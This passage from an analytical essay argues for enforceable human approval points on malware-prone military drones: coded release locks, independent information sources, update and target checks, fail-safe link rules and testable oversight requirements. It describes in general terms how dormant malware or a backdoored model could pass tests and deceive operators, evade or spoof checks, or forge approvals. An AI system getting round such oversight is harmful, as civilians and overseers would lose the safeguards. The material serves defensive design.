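A refusal can also prevent wrongful strikes by other aircraft. Suppose 100 aircraft with the same malware each make their first request at about the same time, each to a different operator, and *p* is 90 percent. About ten operators will refuse. If their refusals prompt the other operators to pause, the fleet makes about 90 wrongful strikes. If each operator carries on independently, it makes about 420.

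All of these figures depend on each decision being independent, which is unlikely in practice. An operator who has just seen an ambulance burn will check the next request more carefully. But if malware shows all 100 operators the same convincing picture, all of them may approve. The invented figures show how the result depends on *p*, but they don't measure *p* for a real crew.

### What an effective decision point needs

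In this calculation, the value of human approval depends on whether malware can bypass the person and how often the person wrongly says yes.

Malware can't bypass human approval if something outside the infected software enforces it. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States has fitted to many of its nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Higher command releases the code needed to arm the weapon only with an authorised order. Because the lock is part of the weapon, neither a thief nor a crew deceived by a false order can arm the weapon without that code.

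The locks are meant to stop unauthorised people, so their record is little evidence of how well they would stop malware, but the principle transfers well. In the example aircraft, a small circuit next to the release mechanism could refuse to drop a munition without a valid code. The operator would create the code on a device that shares no software with the ground station. Each code would work once, for one munition and one set of coordinates. The mission computer would pass the code to the circuit but couldn't generate one. Malware on that computer could block or delay an approval but couldn't forge or reuse one. The munition would also have to take its coordinates from the circuit, or malware could redirect it after the operator had approved a legitimate target.

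A lock like this can also fail by blocking an authorized attack. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that nuclear planners face an "always/never" dilemma: they want the weapon always to work when the proper authority orders it and never to work otherwise, but a safeguard that helps with one tends to hurt the other. On a drone, a lost code means a missed strike on a radar, so designers can give much more weight to "never" than they can on a nuclear weapon.

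To keep *p* low, the operator needs information from an independent source. Petrov had the ground radars, while the Patriot crew had little beyond the system that had made the mistake. For the example aircraft, the source might be a picture from another type of drone or a report from troops near the target, but not a second window on the same ground station.

The operator also needs time to judge. A minute was too short for a Patriot crew with an ambiguous radar track, but a few seconds can be enough when the evidence is clear. Scharre quotes an account of an American F-15E crew guiding a missile towards a suspected radar in Serbia in 1999. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. But the picture came from the missile's own sensor, so malware in the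 missile could have hidden the church.

Finally, the operator needs the authority to refuse. Petrov arguably didn't have it, and a safeguard is unreliable if it works only when an officer departs from doctrine. Authority also depends partly on how commanders treat mistakes. If a commander punishes an operator for missing a real radar but excuses a wrongful strike as the computer's fault, the operator will learn to approve strikes. The rules should protect an operator who refuses in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

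### Where to put the decision points

An owner could require human approval at several stages, from accepting new software to releasing a munition. These stages differ in how much time a person has to decide and how serious the consequences are.

| Decision | Time to judge | Possible independent check | What a wrong approval exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept an update | Days or weeks | Tests on a separate aircraft; a second build of the program | Up to 1,000 aircraft |
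| Load a mission | Minutes or hours | A separate computer that reads the plan back from the aircraft | Every aircraft given that plan |
| Approve a target | Seconds or minutes | A picture or report from another source | One strike |
| Release a weapon | Seconds | A last look at the target area | One munition |
| Return a suspect aircraft to service | Days | Inspection by people outside the unit | One aircraft, or the fleet if all share the fault |

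For a fleet, the decision whether to accept an update matters most, because a single refusal can protect every aircraft. The person making it also has time to review the update and doesn't have to decide under fire. But that person can still miss dormant malware, which can pass every test and may carry a valid signature.

A planner approving a mission can catch malware in the ground station that alters flight plans, provided that he doesn't check the plan on the infected machine. He can use a separate computer to read the waypoints back from the aircraft and compare them with the ones he chose. This takes a few minutes and should be easier than judging a blurred picture, because the check has a clear right answer.

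Target approval is the only one of these steps that can catch corrupted target selection whatever its cause. The operator sees the target the aircraft proposes, whether the malware came from a supplier, a USB drive or a backdoored model. But the operator has little time and is tempted to trust the machine, so approval works better as a backup to the slower checks than as a substitute for them.

A separate approval for weapon release adds little if the same person looks at the same screen twice. It is useful if several minutes pass between the two approvals, because the scene may have changed. For example, a bus may have stopped beside the radar. Otherwise, the coded circuit can enforce the approval the operator has already given.

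Owners may neglect the decision to return a suspect aircraft to service, because by then everybody wants it back. The Bundeswehr's Quantum Systems drones were flying again soon after their grounding, and the public doesn't know what evidence satisfied the people who cleared them. Somebody who doesn't need the aircraft for the next day's mission should make the decision. That person should be able to ask for proof that the software is clean, since an aircraft with dormant malware could also run without further trouble.

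If an owner could keep a human at only two of these decision points, updates and targets would be sensible choices. The update check can prevent the largest loss, and the target check can limit the harm when the update check fails.

### Operators who trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without enough scrutiny. Hawley's account of the Patriot is the strongest evidence against relying on human approval, because he had warned about automated air defence in a 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

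People are bad at staying alert while nothing happens, and operators lose the skill to take over from an automated system because they rarely practise it. An Army general told Hawley's laboratory that the operator's job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

Dormant malware makes this problem worse because long periods of good performance make operators complacent. An infected aircraft may propose correct targets for months before the malware activates. By the time it proposes a wrong one, its operator will have come to see refusing as a waste of time.

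Training can help. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications and added oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley welcomes these changes but says similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. He wants crews to train on hard cases instead of rote drills and to stay in the job long enough to become experts.

An owner can also estimate *p* before a war. Trainers could slip wrong targets into exercises without warning and count how many the operators approve. If operators approved about 90 percent of them, the approval step would be stopping only about one wrong target in ten. The estimate would probably be too low, since people are more careful when they suspect a test.

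### Attacks too fast for a person

Malware can act in thousandths of a second, far faster than an operator. That speed matters less when a weapon needs the operator's approval, because the release mechanism stays locked until she gives it.

The objection that human approval takes too long is much stronger when the enemy's weapons are fast. If 30 missiles are approaching a ship, a crew that approves each interception separately may not finish in time. Scharre reports that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can be set to fire unless a person intervenes. Hawley also accepts that automatic fire is sometimes necessary against a large missile attack.

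Automatic defensive weapons have safeguards that a distant drone lacks. They defend bases, ships and vehicles where people are present, and they target objects rather than people. Their crews can also physically disable them, while a remote supervisor has to work through software, which malware in the weapon might also control. An owner who accepts automatic fire for defence should therefore keep a switch that can disable the weapon without using its computer.

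Even some fast defences leave time for a person to approve firing. The American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, tracks the incoming round, aims the gun and marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to approve firing. That person still needs time to think. Scharre notes that in chess games with 30 to 60 seconds a move, a human partner added nothing to the computer's play and might even make it worse.

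When people can't approve each action separately, they can approve the rules beforehand. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes this practice with Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system. Before each deployment, a group of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and prepares sets of rules for automated behaviour, which the captain can activate. The group has more time to debate than a sailor facing an incoming missile. But the group can't foresee every situation, and its approval offers little protection if malware can alter the rules afterwards.

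Attacking a radar rarely requires this kind of speed. The radar's crew may move it within ten minutes, but a human who takes one minute to approve the attack will usually be in time. Speed is therefore a good reason to automate defence but a weaker one to let an attack drone choose its own targets.

### When the link fails

An operator can't approve a target if she loses contact with the aircraft. Scharre describes three rules that designers could choose for this situation. A "fail-safe" aircraft attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. A "fail-dangerous" aircraft may also use limited lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" aircraft may attack new targets without approval.

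For an aircraft that may contain malware, fail-deadly is the worst choice because an enemy could remove the human check just by jamming the link. Fail-dangerous is vulnerable in a less obvious way, since malware that can make the aircraft falsely detect incoming fire could trigger an attack under its self-defence rules.

A nearby controller can sometimes replace a distant one. Scharre points out that jamming rarely blocks all communication, and that capable militaries will have jam-resistant links with a short range and limited capacity. Controllers in a crewed aircraft some way behind the drones could use these links to approve each target. This would put people closer to danger, which drones were partly meant to avoid.

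If no link will work, a person can still approve the attack before launch and limit its area and time. For example, a commander might allow one of the example aircraft to attack radar vehicles inside a 10 km by 10 km square for 30 minutes, using no more than two munitions. She could first check the square for hospitals, friendly troops and busy roads. A corrupted aircraft could then make at most two wrongful strikes, and only inside the square she had checked.

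This works only if malware can't change the limits. The release circuit would need its own clock and its own way to find its position. The clock is easier to protect, because an enemy can spoof a satellite-navigation signal but has no similar way to speed up a sealed clock.

Advance approval also becomes a weaker check the longer it lasts. A HARM missile flies for only a few minutes, so the scene below will probably resemble the one its crew approved. A Harpy searches for hours, which gives the scene more time to change. A commander who approves a six-hour search over a province has not judged any particular strike.

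### Operators who are deceived or impersonated

An essay from Dakota Digital Academy calls human thought and action the "ultimate unhackable code". It argues that an enemy who wins over a soldier causes only local harm, and cites the Afghan soldiers who attacked American troops during the war in Afghanistan. Those attacks could not spread from person to person at the speed of a computer network.

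Malware cannot spread to a human operator as it spreads between machines, but that does not make the operator unhackable, because malware can deceive even a loyal operator by showing her false information. Careful thought won't protect her if everything she sees is false, so she needs a source of information that is independent of the system.

An enemy with a stolen password can approve actions without fooling the operator. Requiring a physical device for each approval makes this harder, and requiring two people in different places makes it harder still. No approval step can stop an enemy who controls every device and person it depends on. Limiting how much each pair can approve in an hour would at least give someone else time to notice.

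### The cost of being slower than the enemy

An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. If such weapons won battles, other militaries would feel pressure to adopt them. Feldman and colleagues expect this pressure to reduce people to monitoring a kill switch unless a treaty prevents it.

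One reason to keep humans at key decision points is that their approval needn't take long. The machine can fly, search, aim and prepare the attack, leaving a person to make one decision. If that decision takes 20 seconds in an attack that lasts 40 minutes from takeoff, removing the person shortens the attack by less than 1 percent. The delay matters much more in a close fight between drones, where 20 seconds may decide which one survives.

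Speed also helps the enemy if the weapon is infected. Without approval steps, an infected fleet can attack the wrong targets as quickly as it would have attacked the right ones. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down nearly 10 percent within minutes. Exchanges now use circuit breakers that pause trading during such falls, but Scharre points out that nobody can pause a war this way. Each military would have to build circuit breakers into its own systems.

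This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a country that faces defeat may reasonably prefer a fast fleet with some risk of hijacking to a safer one that loses. Scharre accepts that states in such danger may take larger risks. The case for human approval is strongest when a military has time to spare, many civilians or friendly troops are nearby, and the weapon carries enough munitions for a long series of errors.

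### What governments have promised

Governments have endorsed human control in vague terms. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that American officers strongly believe people should stay "in the loop", but the US directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The White House ordered the Pentagon to review that directive in 2026. United Nations talks have also covered human control, but any treaty is still at least two years away.

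In *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety of Trustworthy Autonomous Weapon*, a review presented at a 2025 conference on cyber warfare, Maathuis and Cools call meaningful human control a "fundamental safety mechanism". The review collects other people's proposals and doesn't test whether human control works against malware.

The Patriot's history suggests that a loosely worded requirement for human control won't be enough. Hawley says American air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

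A more useful rule would set requirements that an inspector can test. A red team could take over the mission computer and try to release a dummy munition without a code. Trainers could report how many planted wrong targets their crews approved. An inspector could also ask how many operators refused a strike in the past year and what happened to them afterwards.
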